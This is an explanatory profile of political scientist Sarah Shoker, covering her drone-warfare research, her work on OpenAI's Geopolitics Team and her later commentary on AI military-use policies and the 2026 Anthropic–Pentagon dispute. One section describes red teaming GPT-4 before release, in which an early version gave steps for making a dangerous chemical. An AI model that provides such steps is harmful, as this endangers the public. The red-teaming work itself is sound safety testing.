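# Sarah Shoker: from research on drone warfare to OpenAI's geopolitics team and after

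## What did Sarah Shoker study in Canada, and what did she find about drone warfare?

Sarah Shoker is a political scientist who works on technology and war. She wrote her doctoral thesis in Canada on how the United States classed men as combatants in its counterinsurgency and drone campaigns. In 2021 she joined OpenAI, where for about three years she led the Geopolitics Team, which studied how AI affects international security. She left in June 2025 and is now a Senior Research Scholar at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

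### Degrees and posts up to 2021

Shoker took her bachelor's and master's degrees in political science at the University of Saskatchewan. For her master's, she studied why men and women joined the Tamil Tigers, the separatist army in Sri Lanka's civil war, and whether the group recruited them differently. In her doctoral thesis, *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2018), Shoker recalls that a committee member at her master's defence in 2012 asked why this was political science, and that she muttered something about Hobbes. A good part of the thesis's second chapter addresses that question, arguing that gender and the testimony of ordinary soldiers belong at the centre of the study of international relations.

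She wrote that thesis at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, under J. Marshall Beier, and completed it in April 2018. Most of the other dates come from *Sarah Shoker Ph D*, a profile on the career site The Org. According to the profile, she taught political science at McMaster as a sessional lecturer from August 2017, founded and ran Glassbox Inc. from February 2019, and held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Waterloo from August 2019, researching public policy, international relations and cybersecurity. It lists all three roles as ending in September 2021, the same month it lists her as starting at OpenAI. Palgrave Macmillan, which published her book in 2020, confirms the Waterloo fellowship. The book has the same subject as the thesis and nearly the same title.

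### The puzzle

In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the Obama administration left all military-age males out of its count of civilian deaths in the areas where it flew armed drones. The US military uses the label "military-age male" for boys and men it judges old enough to fight, officially from age sixteen, whatever they are doing. Shoker set out to explain why the count excluded unarmed boys and men.

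Treating the male half of a population as suspects seems to conflict with US counterinsurgency doctrine. The manual that the Army and Marine Corps issued in 2006 taught that insurgents and governments compete for the population's support, and that killing civilians creates new enemies.

Shoker disputes the common explanation that officials cheated because they wanted a low civilian casualty count. She heard it often at conferences and calls it the "PR defense". If a low count had been the whole aim, she argues, officials could have left out women over sixteen as well. They also never announced the rule; journalists exposed it. And soldiers applied the label mainly to living people, over the radio and at checkpoints, when deciding whom to watch, search or detain.

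The first reply is the weakest, since the public would hardly have believed that the dead women were fighters. Shoker answers that this concedes her point about gender. The third seems much better, because a wish for good publicity does not explain a term that soldiers used among themselves. None of the three rules out that officials also welcomed the low count, and Shoker grants that they had an incentive to keep it low.

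### What she had to go on

She drew on military manuals and reports, the technical capacities of the drones, and interviews with six people who had served in counterinsurgency or drone operations. She spoke to most of them through an encrypted calling app, for one and a half to three hours, and gave each a unisex pseudonym.

Shoker is open about the weaknesses of her interview sample. Veterans of the drone programme rarely identify themselves, so she began with people who had already spoken to the press and let them introduce her to others. Most of the six had left the service partly because they had come to object to what they saw. She defends the choice by arguing that officials already dominate the public record, and she checked the interviews against documents and other veterans' statements. Those checks are a reasonable safeguard for facts about procedure, but they help less with establishing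 how common a practice was.

Shoker could not fill other gaps. The US government has never released the criteria it uses to decide that a stranger's behaviour marks him as a militant. Several of her interviewees did not know why the count left men out, and the one who did, "Kris", was repeating a commander's explanation. She does not try to estimate how many men died because of the label. She uses what she calls a "constitutive" method, examining how certain ideas and institutions made a practice possible and even reasonable to those who carried it out, rather than isolating one factor and testing whether it caused the outcome.

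### How sex and age came to stand in for fighting

The label is older than the War on Terror. Colin Powell, later Secretary of State, described its use in Vietnam in his memoirs. If a helicopter crew spotted a peasant who looked suspicious, a possible "MAM", the pilot fired in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took this as proof of hostile intent and fired at him. Shoker traces the underlying idea to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who held that women lacked the authority and the reason to make war. On that view, women are innocent by nature and boys are future fighters.

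After Vietnam, the US military became far more careful about the law. In 1974 the Pentagon ordered its lawyers to ensure that operations complied with the law of war. About 350 attorneys deployed with allied troops for the Gulf War of 1991, and more than 2,200 military lawyers deployed for the later war in Iraq. Shoker's most distinctive claim is that the label "military-age male", though crude, was easily compatible with this legal caution.

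Her argument depends on the principles of distinction, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Proportionality therefore requires somebody to estimate beforehand who is likely to be a civilian. Officers facing an enemy without uniforms needed a visible sign to base that estimate on, and the label "military-age male" gave them one. It let soldiers treat such males as a risk without openly stripping them of their legal status as civilians, which would have been plainly illegal.

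In Iraq, for example, US forces let women and children leave Fallujah before the assault of November 2004 but turned back males aged 16 to 55. The rules for opening fire also changed during the war. At first soldiers could shoot members of forces that their commanders had declared hostile. From late 2005, after too many civilians had died at checkpoints and around convoys, soldiers had to judge people by their conduct, including signs of "hostile intent". Military lawyers credited the change with saving lives. Shoker does not deny this, but she points out that soldiers now had to predict what a person was about to do, and that this habit carried over into drone warfare, where nobody on the ground could shout a warning first and see how the person reacted.

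Drone crews could also judge sex from camera footage much better than age. Shoker's interviewees said they could tell men from women by clothing and gait, even when a man had dressed as a woman to avoid attention, but telling a boy of thirteen from a man of twenty was nearly impossible. The "military-age" part of the label was therefore often a guess, based on what crews had learned about Muslim societies, which was that women stay indoors and a boy leaves their company when he becomes a man. Kris's commander had said this happened at about twelve. Another veteran, "Corey", said that age never came up in descriptions of a target. If a boy was out among the men, the crew assumed he was old enough to count as military-age.

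### From the screen to the strike

The US carried out two kinds of drone strike. Personality strikes targeted known individuals. Signature strikes targeted people, often unidentified, whose "pattern of life" (where they went, whom they met, what they carried) resembled a militant's.

Shoker finds that a person's sex mattered in both. In November 2002 the CIA killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, along with the other men in his vehicle. The women in the party were travelling in a second vehicle, and an official later said that the agency would not have fired if the women had been in his. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, likewise said that strikes normally did not go ahead when women and children were present. For men, however, being near a suspect was treated as incriminating. An anonymous CIA official told *The New York Times* that al-Qaeda was too paranoid to give lifts to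 innocent neighbours.

Kris recalled that a crew had permission to strike if it was more than 45 percent sure that the people on screen were not civilians. Taken literally, this would allow an attack on people who were more likely civilians than not, whereas the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The figure is alarming, but it rests on one person's memory, and Kris was not certain of it. Another interviewee, "Alex", remembered stricter rules in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, when three separate reports had to agree before a strike. Shoker holds that her interviewees never contradicted one another on matters of fact. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, though perhaps Kris and Alex served under different rules.

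### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

A US attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, best illustrates her argument. US forces killed between 15 and 23 civilians after surveillance by a Predator drone crew. Shoker draws on testimony from the military's heavily redacted investigation report.

Screeners, the analysts who watch the video and type what they see into a chat channel, had told the crew there might be children in the group. The pilot was sceptical and said that if a child was assisting the military-age male, "that means he's guilty".

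Investigators later tried to establish what the people involved had meant by "child" and "adolescent". The primary screener said that adolescents were seven to thirteen years old and that in war they count as dangerous. Other testimony put the range at nine to fourteen. A major considered adolescents to be children, and not hostile, but said that usage varied among screeners. The protection a nine-year-old received therefore depended on which analyst was on shift. Shoker notes that neither US nor international law has a category of adolescence in this context.

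This is strong evidence for her account of targeting, because the pilot inferred a boy's guilt from the people around him before anyone had fired. It is not evidence about the counting rule, since the dead of Uruzgan were recorded as civilians. Evidence about that rule has to come from the totals.

### Counting the dead

US officials long gave very low figures for civilian deaths. The CIA maintained that its drones had killed no civilians in 2011, and officials in 2012 spoke of "single digits". In 2016, under legal pressure from the American Civil Liberties Union and others, the government published an estimate for strikes between 2009 and 2015 in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. Shoker compares it with the count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation that tracked the strikes.

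| | US government | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 64 to 116 | 380 to 801 |
| Minimum total killed | 2,436 | 2,753 |

The totals are fairly close, but the civilian figures differ by a factor of six or more. Shoker concludes that this is mostly because the Bureau counted unarmed men as civilians and the government did not.

The conclusion is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. If the government had only reclassified a few hundred civilian men as combatants, its combatant count should be higher than the Bureau's. But subtracting the lowest civilian figure from the lowest total leaves 2,372 other dead in the government's count and 2,373 in the Bureau's. On these numbers, the Bureau found some 300 civilian deaths that the government did not record at all. With the Bureau's upper figure of 801 civilians, the government's count of other dead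 is roughly 400 higher than the Bureau's, as Shoker expects. Neither subtraction should carry much weight, because the lowest figures in two separate ranges may not correspond. The Bureau's definition could also count a militant who was not holding a weapon as a civilian. The 2012 newspaper report and the officials who spoke to it remain better evidence for the counting rule.

Officials also disputed the claim by saying that they did not automatically assume military-age males were combatants. Glyn Williams, a scholar whom Shoker quotes, wrote that a man had to do something suspicious before the CIA would select him. Shoker accepts that the label never permitted shooting every man, but argues that it lowered the threshold for firing. Kris told her that being a man with a gun had figured in a decision to fire, and that a great many men in Afghanistan carry guns.

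John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, defended drones by saying that no earlier weapon had allowed the US to distinguish so well between terrorists and civilians. The scholars Daniel Byman and Michael Lewis argued that drones kill fewer civilians than jets or cruise missiles because crews can watch for hours before firing and the warheads are small. Shoker concedes most of this. She cites a 28 percent fall in civilian deaths in Afghanistan after General Stanley McChrystal took command in 2009 and made drones part of his strategy, and she regards the one study that found drones deadlier than conventional aircraft as a minority position.

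She answers that a smaller explosion kills fewer people without killing a higher proportion of combatants. She cites a figure from the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, that 1,147 people had died in the killing of 41 militants by November 2014, and works out a "precision rate" of 3.45 percent. This goes too far, because it counts all the other dead as mistakes. The researchers agree that most of them were unidentified, and an unidentified man may or may not have been a fighter. The same institute estimated about 1,300 civilians among 8,000 dead, or roughly one in six, which is a serious toll but far below the 96 percent her rate implies. (Shoker elsewhere writes "at least 1 in 16", which does not fit those totals and looks like a slip.)

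Still, her main reason for thinking that the label weakened civilian protection does not depend on the exact ratio. If planners leave men out when they estimate civilian harm, the estimate is lower and more strikes pass the test of proportionality. If officials leave the same men out afterwards, the strikes seem to have been precise and nobody has a reason to revise the estimate, so errors about men become very hard to notice. She also objects on moral grounds that people died for what others expected them to do. And she sees a practical problem in Pakistan's tribal areas, where the Pashtun code of honour obliges people to shelter a fugitive. An insurgent who used that custom made suspects of all the men around him, and the code also recognises a right to revenge.

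### Algorithms, and the book of 2020

The thesis also contains an early version of an argument about AI. In 2009 alone, the US Air Force collected about 24 years' worth of video, more than its analysts could keep up with. The military came to see the analysts as the bottleneck and began to look for software to take over some of their work. Shoker argues that such software would not make the choice of targets objective, because people decide what goes into it and what it should look for.

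One of her examples is a simulation that US Army analysts built to predict how a population would respond to military activity. It used Bayesian statistics, a method for revising probabilities as new evidence comes in. In the analysts' illustration, the military-age male believes that the government owes him "a job with honor and power" and that violence is acceptable. Shoker doesn't dispute the mathematics, but she points out that the analysts assigned him these beliefs at the start rather than calculating them.

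A second example is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that used more than 80 factors, such as travel and relationships, to score how likely people were to be militants. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, had the highest score of everyone who travelled between Peshawar and Lahore. His movements resembled those of insurgents because he interviewed them for his job.

In her book *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, Shoker (2020) takes this further by naming religion and race, alongside gender and age, as biases that shape how US personnel interpret the battlefield. The closing chapters cover AI and autonomy in weapons, including autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. There she connects algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats some groups worse than others, with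 the way civilians are mistaken for combatants.

Software trained on past surveillance records, in which analysts marked men outdoors as combatants, would learn to do the same, but faster and with no one like Alex or Kris to describe it afterwards. In 2020 this was a forecast, based on how people had used the label "military-age male" for decades. The examples in the thesis support it only indirectly. The Army's simulation modelled opinion and did not pick targets. SKYNET's known error came from a journalist's travel, and there is no sign that his sex made the difference.

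## What did she do at OpenAI between 2021 and 2025?

Shoker joined OpenAI as a research scientist in 2021, in September according to The Org. This was a year before ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI banned all military use of its models at the time. She led the Geopolitics Team for about three years, then joined two other teams before deciding to leave, according to her early 2026 essay *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. She does not name the two teams or say why she left.

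She worked at OpenAI for about three years and nine months. If she led the team for three of those years, she must have taken charge soon after arriving, probably by the middle of 2022.

### The Geopolitics Team

The team belonged to Policy Research, a larger group that studied OpenAI's effects on the world. Chahal, a researcher on the team, described the group's work as informing both OpenAI and people outside it. In an undated job advertisement, *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, OpenAI asked Policy Research to recommend policies "at OpenAI and elsewhere", and counted laws, safety requirements and industry norms as policies.

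At least two other researchers worked on the team. Alan Hickey studied competition between countries and technologies with both civilian and military uses, according to Lawfare's *Alan Hickey*, a contributor's biography. Husan Chahal joined in February 2023 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, according to The Org's *Husan Chahal*. Shoker's own biography, Lawfare's *Sarah Shoker*, describes the subject more broadly as the impact of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) on international security and global stability.

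The advertisement raised the questions of how foreign governments might react to OpenAI's advances, and what people who monitor AI could learn from the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. A second advertisement, *Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, probably came later, since it lists a publication from August 2023 among the team's past successes. By then the team was also working on global health, on the risks of AI in defence, and on prototype tools for checking whether states comply with non-proliferation treaties. OpenAI particularly wanted applicants who studied the global south, including the use of AI in conflicts there.

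Both advertisements required researchers to explain potential harms and benefits to OpenAI's decision-makers. The first also promised them the freedom to publish and to work with outside scholars, but the company reviewed research before publication, as Miles Brundage mentions in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. Brundage had run Policy Research and then its successor, AGI Readiness. He thought some constraints were reasonable and had helped write the rules, but by the time he left in October 2024 he found them too restrictive. OpenAI then spread most of AGI Readiness among other teams. Shoker may have changed teams around the same time, though she gives no date in her own account.

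### Inside the company: GPT-4

Little of the team's internal advice is public. The main exception concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) list only Shoker under red teaming for non-proliferation, international humanitarian law and national security. Red teamers try to get dangerous answers out of a model before its release, so that the company can train it to refuse.

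OpenAI also brought in more than fifty experts for this kind of testing, some of them in international security. In one published example, an early version of GPT-4 gave steps for making a dangerous chemical with kitchen supplies, and the released version refused. OpenAI does not say who found the problem. In the second job advertisement, it says the Geopolitics Team made it the first AI lab to test models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That claim is promotional, but the credits confirm that Shoker worked on proliferation before the launch.

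OpenAI also credited her, Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe with "acceleration forecasting". OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would push other developers to hurry and cut corners on safety. It recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how different launch plans would affect signs of such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would slow it.

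A company with a new product might not welcome this advice. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of the same worry, but it doesn't say whether the forecasts changed its plans. It added that a quiet launch helps less when anyone can easily try the new abilities.

A related study of GPT-4's effect on international stability found that the most likely effect was higher demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed things that could speed up a race, including government innovation policies, informal alliances and scientists sharing know-how. OpenAI called its forecasting "still experimental" and published no probabilities in its account of the work, so outsiders cannot score the predictions against what happened.

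### A Cold War idea for AI

The Geopolitics Team's main publication, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, August 2023), reports on a workshop the team hosted with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, where Shoker now works. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society heard presentations and then designed proposals in small groups. The paper's 23 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and researchers from several think tanks. The first two, Shoker and Reddie, are listed in order of contribution.

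A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, that rivals take to reduce the risk of fighting over a misunderstanding. During the Cold War, governments set up direct telephone lines and agreed how hostile navies should behave when they met at sea. They also invited foreign observers to military exercises, so that the other side would be less likely to mistake an exercise for an attack and mobilise. Governments could do all this without being on good terms.

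Shoker and colleagues had in mind foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. UN talks on conventional weapons mostly leave such models out, because a chatbot is not obviously a weapon, even if it can affect a war. Treaties are also slow to negotiate, while the models change every few months. Voluntary measures can start small, and governments can drop them if they stop working.

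The paper also argues that rivals can share safety research while keeping capabilities research to themselves, because the two are largely separate. This seems right for a method of marking AI images, but less so for tests of dangerous abilities, since a rival could learn what to look for from a good test of whether a model can help with weapons.

### What the workshop proposed

**Hotlines** would let a government ask whether a person or a machine was behind an alarming act, and warn a rival which acts it would not tolerate. The authors acknowledge that a hotline only works if the other side answers. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defense secretary. One explanation they cite is that Chinese officers thought such contacts made the Americans feel free to take risks.

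They use Iran Air Flight 655 to show why machines make communication harder. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing 290 people. In their account, the ship's Aegis system first identified the plane as military. The commander of a nearby US ship, the USS *Sides*, had correctly worked out that it was civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than himself and kept quiet. The case is a good example of trusting a machine too much, but a poor argument for hotlines between states, because the missing message was between two ships of the same navy.

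A **system card** is a document in which a developer explains what a model is for, where it fails and what red teamers found. Rivals who have read it can better interpret strange behaviour by a military system, without the developer having to hand over the model. But outsiders usually cannot check the contents, and a hostile state may have reasons to exaggerate or hide its model's abilities. The paper also suggests that governments publish how they test and approve military AI, or at least name the officials who sign off on the riskiest systems.

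**Provenance and watermarks.** In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. A cryptographic record attached to a file can show which model made it and who edited it later, while a watermark hides a pattern in the content itself. Rewording a text can remove its watermark, and ordinary image compression can remove some watermarks from pictures. States that prefer deniable operations may not want either method, but any government could promise to label its own diplomatic material without waiting for others.

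**Joint exercises.** Companies and governments could red-team models together. Thousands of cyber experts from 32 countries did this with computer networks in a 2022 NATO exercise. In a table-top exercise, officials would talk through an imaginary crisis and learn one another's emergency procedures. The authors concede that even a simulation is hard to organise where trust is low.

**Shared datasets and tests.** Companies could pool examples of requests that a model should refuse, such as questions about nerve agents. This would help small developers who cannot afford their own experts. US export law restricts some of the relevant information, so companies tend to test with public material. Refusals also cover only dangers that somebody has already found.

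### Incident sharing: the case of the USS *John S. McCain*

The remaining proposal was a database of security incidents involving foundation models, similar to the systems airlines use to report near misses. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the need with a 2017 collision off Singapore, in which the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* misunderstood the settings of the ship's new touchscreen controls and ten sailors died.

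If navies had already had such a scheme, the US Navy would have filed a report on the controls, the settings and what the crew believed was happening. A trusted third party would have removed the secrets and shared the rest. Other navies installing touchscreens could then have changed the design or retrained their crews, and a rival could have learned that the ship's odd movements were a mistake.

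The last benefit would probably have come too late, because American investigators published their accident report in August 2019, two years after the collision. A rival captain trying to understand a ship's behaviour on the night would need a hotline, since incident reports are better for preventing future accidents.

With AI models, it is also unclear what to report. Workshop participants could not settle whether an "incident" means a newly discovered ability, such as designing a dangerous pathogen, or large-scale misuse of a model, for example to spread disinformation. They also did not settle why a company would report its own incidents, or how anyone could check its account without exposing trade secrets and users' data. Public incident databases existed in 2023, but they consisted mainly of cases found by journalists, such as a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon.

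### Who took up the measures?

The authors foresaw three general obstacles. Diplomats often know less about the technology than the companies do. Nobody had agreed who would run the schemes or pay for them. The workshop's main incentive, access to shared data, might not interest the United States and China, which already have plenty of data. None of the authors lists a Chinese affiliation, though some participants stayed anonymous, so the paper is a weak guide to what the Chinese government would accept.

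Companies have mostly adopted the measures they can carry out alone. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 before the paper appeared, and in its *Usage policies* (2026) it still promises to publish what its systems can and can't do. In 2023 leading companies also promised the White House that they would work on watermarks and provenance for images and audio, and several joined a public red-teaming event. The workshop deserves credit for applying this work to relations between states, though the work was already under way.

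According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, governments had such measures on the agenda of UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, though that is still a long way from an agreement.

### Why chips are easier to govern than software

The workshop paper cast doubt on relying on hardware to prevent misuse, on the grounds that better algorithms and freely available models would let people get around controls on chips. Six months later, Shoker was listed thirteenth of nineteen authors on Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which made the case for such controls. She was not one of its eight primary authors, and the paper carries a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so it is not a reliable guide to her own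 views.

The paper is about compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count them and measure how much computing they do. Only a few companies control key steps in making chips, such as design and the most advanced lithography, which prints the circuits.

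A government could use these properties to see who is building powerful models, for example by making cloud companies report large training runs. It could also steer chips towards useful projects, or enforce rules by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The authors disagree about which of these policies, if any, would be desirable. Poorly designed policies could expose private data and commercial secrets or concentrate power, so they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls regularly.

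The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Sastry and colleagues also expect better algorithms and hardware to weaken controls on compute, and they concede that some dangerous models need little compute. They give the example of specialised military AI, which is close to Shoker's subject. The controls could slow development of a rival's most ambitious model, but they would probably not stop an army from putting a small model in a drone.

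### The end of the ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare". The new policy included a rule not to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example.

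OpenAI offered two explanations. It first told The Intercept that it wanted a clearer document with principles that are easy to remember. It still gives only this kind of reason in its changelog, which doesn't mention militaries or war. But a spokesman, Niko Felix, added in a later email that some national security work fitted the company's mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said at Davos that week that the old policy had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", as quoted by Futurism, and that many people thought it ruled out projects OpenAI considered worthwhile. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that these projects included early talks about preventing suicide among veterans.

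The second explanation is much more convincing, because OpenAI could have clarified its policy without deleting its clearest rule, but it could not have worked with the Pentagon while that rule stood. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* noted that the company kept its ban on developing weapons. But Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that an army needs much besides weapons. A company could supply the systems around a weapon, including those for command and control, and still say that it had not helped to develop one. When The Intercept asked whether the rule against harm covered all military use, Felix declined to say.

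Shoker writes that colleagues often asked her for "feedback" on the military parts of these policies. She does not say what she told them or whether it changed anything, and no source suggests that she wrote or approved the new wording. OpenAI's GPT-4 credits, from the year before the change, list Kim Malfacini as usage policy lead and do not include Shoker in the group responsible for trust and safety policy.

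OpenAI later signed a deal with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, and in June 2025 a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. OpenAI has not restored the blanket ban. Under the policy in force since 20 November 2026, it must review and approve any national security use. The policy still prohibits developing, procuring or using weapons, but OpenAI can grant chosen partners exceptions to certain restrictions, case by case.

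## What has she done and argued since leaving OpenAI?

By March 2026, nine months after leaving OpenAI, Shoker was a Senior Research Scholar in AI at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which had been her partner in the 2023 workshop. The lab is part of the University of California, Berkeley, and tries to bring academic research on technology and security to policymakers. Its faculty director, Andrew Reddie, is the workshop paper's second author.

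In *Mythos, AI, and Behind the Scenes of Cyber Sabotage and fast16*, an episode of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's podcast, Shoker said that she works mostly on AI in conventional military operations and is especially interested in how people and AI systems interact. In the lab's *AI News Roundup*, she said it was clever of Anthropic to give only about 40 companies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, because its rivals would now have to match that restraint or explain why they had not. She doubted that the restriction would protect anyone for long, since freely available models usually catch up within six months to a year. She also thought that a federal moratorium on data centres would probably slow the development of more capable models, but did not say whether she wanted one.

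She set out her views on military AI most fully in her essay on AI companies' usage policies, which she wrote during a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### The dispute of February and March 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

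On 27 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. Anthropic's chief executive confirmed in Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the formal designation had arrived on 4 March and said the company would challenge it in court.

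Shoker supported the lawsuit. In the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's *The AI-DOD Standoff and the Future of Autonomous Weapons at the Pentagon*, she described the designation as government overreach, although she considered Anthropic's two exceptions "not a high bar to clear at all".

### Vague by design?

In the essay, Shoker argues that frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have no coherent policies on military use. She says their rules are vague and often change, which she thinks suits their leaders because it preserves their "optionality". She wants the companies to be much more open about what they allow, including with their own staff. She adds that the opinions are hers and that she draws only on public reporting.

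OpenAI removed its ban on military use in 2024, which is good evidence that the rules are unstable. Her claim that companies are vague on purpose is harder to establish. She may well know, since colleagues at OpenAI used to ask for her feedback on these rules, but she keeps to public reporting and so gives readers no document or conversation to check. Companies might also write loosely because they cannot foresee every use.

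OpenAI's behaviour the following week makes her explanation more believable. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, promised a fuller account of the Pentagon contract, then told a member of the public that she did not feel obliged to share its wording. The difficulty of foreseeing how OpenAI's technology will be used cannot explain this, though the secrecy of classified work might partly explain it.

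One reader of the essay, who had worked in defence contracting, objected in the comments that Shoker and others neglect the contractors who build AI models into military products. The complaint is fair, since her essay deals almost entirely with AI companies and the government, and a contractor between them makes it even harder to know whose rules apply.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Shoker believes Anthropic was asking for something that was already US policy, and wonders why the Pentagon would fight over it. Perhaps the two sides misunderstood each other. Perhaps the Pentagon took a refusal as an affront to its authority and worried about the next disagreement. Or they may really have disagreed about how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs.

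She calls Directive 3000.09 the "Project Maven" memo, which appears to be a mix-up. The directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. Project Maven is a military AI programme, for which Google was supplying object-detection software in 2018.

The wrong name is a minor error, but she also makes the directive sound stricter than it is. Its main rule requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again from senior officials before the military fields it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or a base by shooting down incoming missiles. Michael Horowitz,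 the official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

Anthropic therefore wanted stricter limits than the existing policy set. It refused to let its model power a kind of weapon that Pentagon officials had the authority to approve, which gave the Pentagon a straightforward reason to object. The last of Shoker's three explanations comes closest to this.

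Other critics think the directive constrains almost nothing. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, points out that the directive never defines "appropriate", that the US government itself calls the word "a flexible term", and that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time.

The first objection goes too far, because the directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask its operator for further input. The second objection is much stronger. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth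 that a rushed revision could cut testing short or weaken commanders' judgement over the use of force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

### What counts as lawful

Shoker thinks Anthropic had good reason to resist the phrase "all lawful purposes", because governments can interpret the law very loosely. She cites the Bush administration lawyers' memos approving torture, and the Obama administration's practice of leaving certain civilians out of its drone casualty counts, which was the subject of her thesis. Experts also disagree about what terms like "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control" require in practice.

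The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) similarly argues that lawfulness is a minimum requirement that does not settle whether the safeguards are adequate. Surveillance is the clearest example. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive noted that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could then combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Shoker mentions this possibility but leaves it for others to examine because her field is military AI.

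Employees of AI companies have asked her whether the "lawful purposes" wording is strong enough to prevent misuse. She answers that it depends on whether they trust their leaders to act when something goes wrong. That trust matters because a company that finds its customer breaking the terms has few options. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, but its leaders would then have to confront the Pentagon soon after watching what happened to Anthropic.

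### Is Anthropic's position one of principle?

Shoker warns against treating Anthropic and Amodei as heroes. She reads Amodei's statement of 26 February as suggesting that he might support fully autonomous weapons without human supervision in some cases, and that he objects to them only because they are unreliable. She calls this "not a morally enlightened position", but says she hopes she has misunderstood him.

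She is right that Amodei's objection is conditional. He wrote that even weapons that take humans "out of the loop entirely" may prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve it. Another critic read him the same way on the radio programme Science Friday, citing a CBS interview in which he accepted such weapons in principle.

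But she leaves out that reliability was not Amodei's only condition. He also wrote that because these weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, they need proper oversight and guardrails, which do not yet exist. Shoker also claims that his position would be looser than existing US policy. That is doubtful, since the directive already allows officials to approve autonomous weapons, though a weapon with no human involvement at all might fail its test of "appropriate" judgement.

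Her practical conclusion still holds after these corrections. Amodei did not say how reliable a model would have to be, what guardrails would satisfy him or who would decide. Anthropic could drop its refusal when its models improve, and outsiders would have no agreed standard for judging whether it did so too soon.

### OpenAI's contract and the word "direct"

On 28 February, OpenAI defended its deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), claiming stronger guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It named three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software it controlled, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved.

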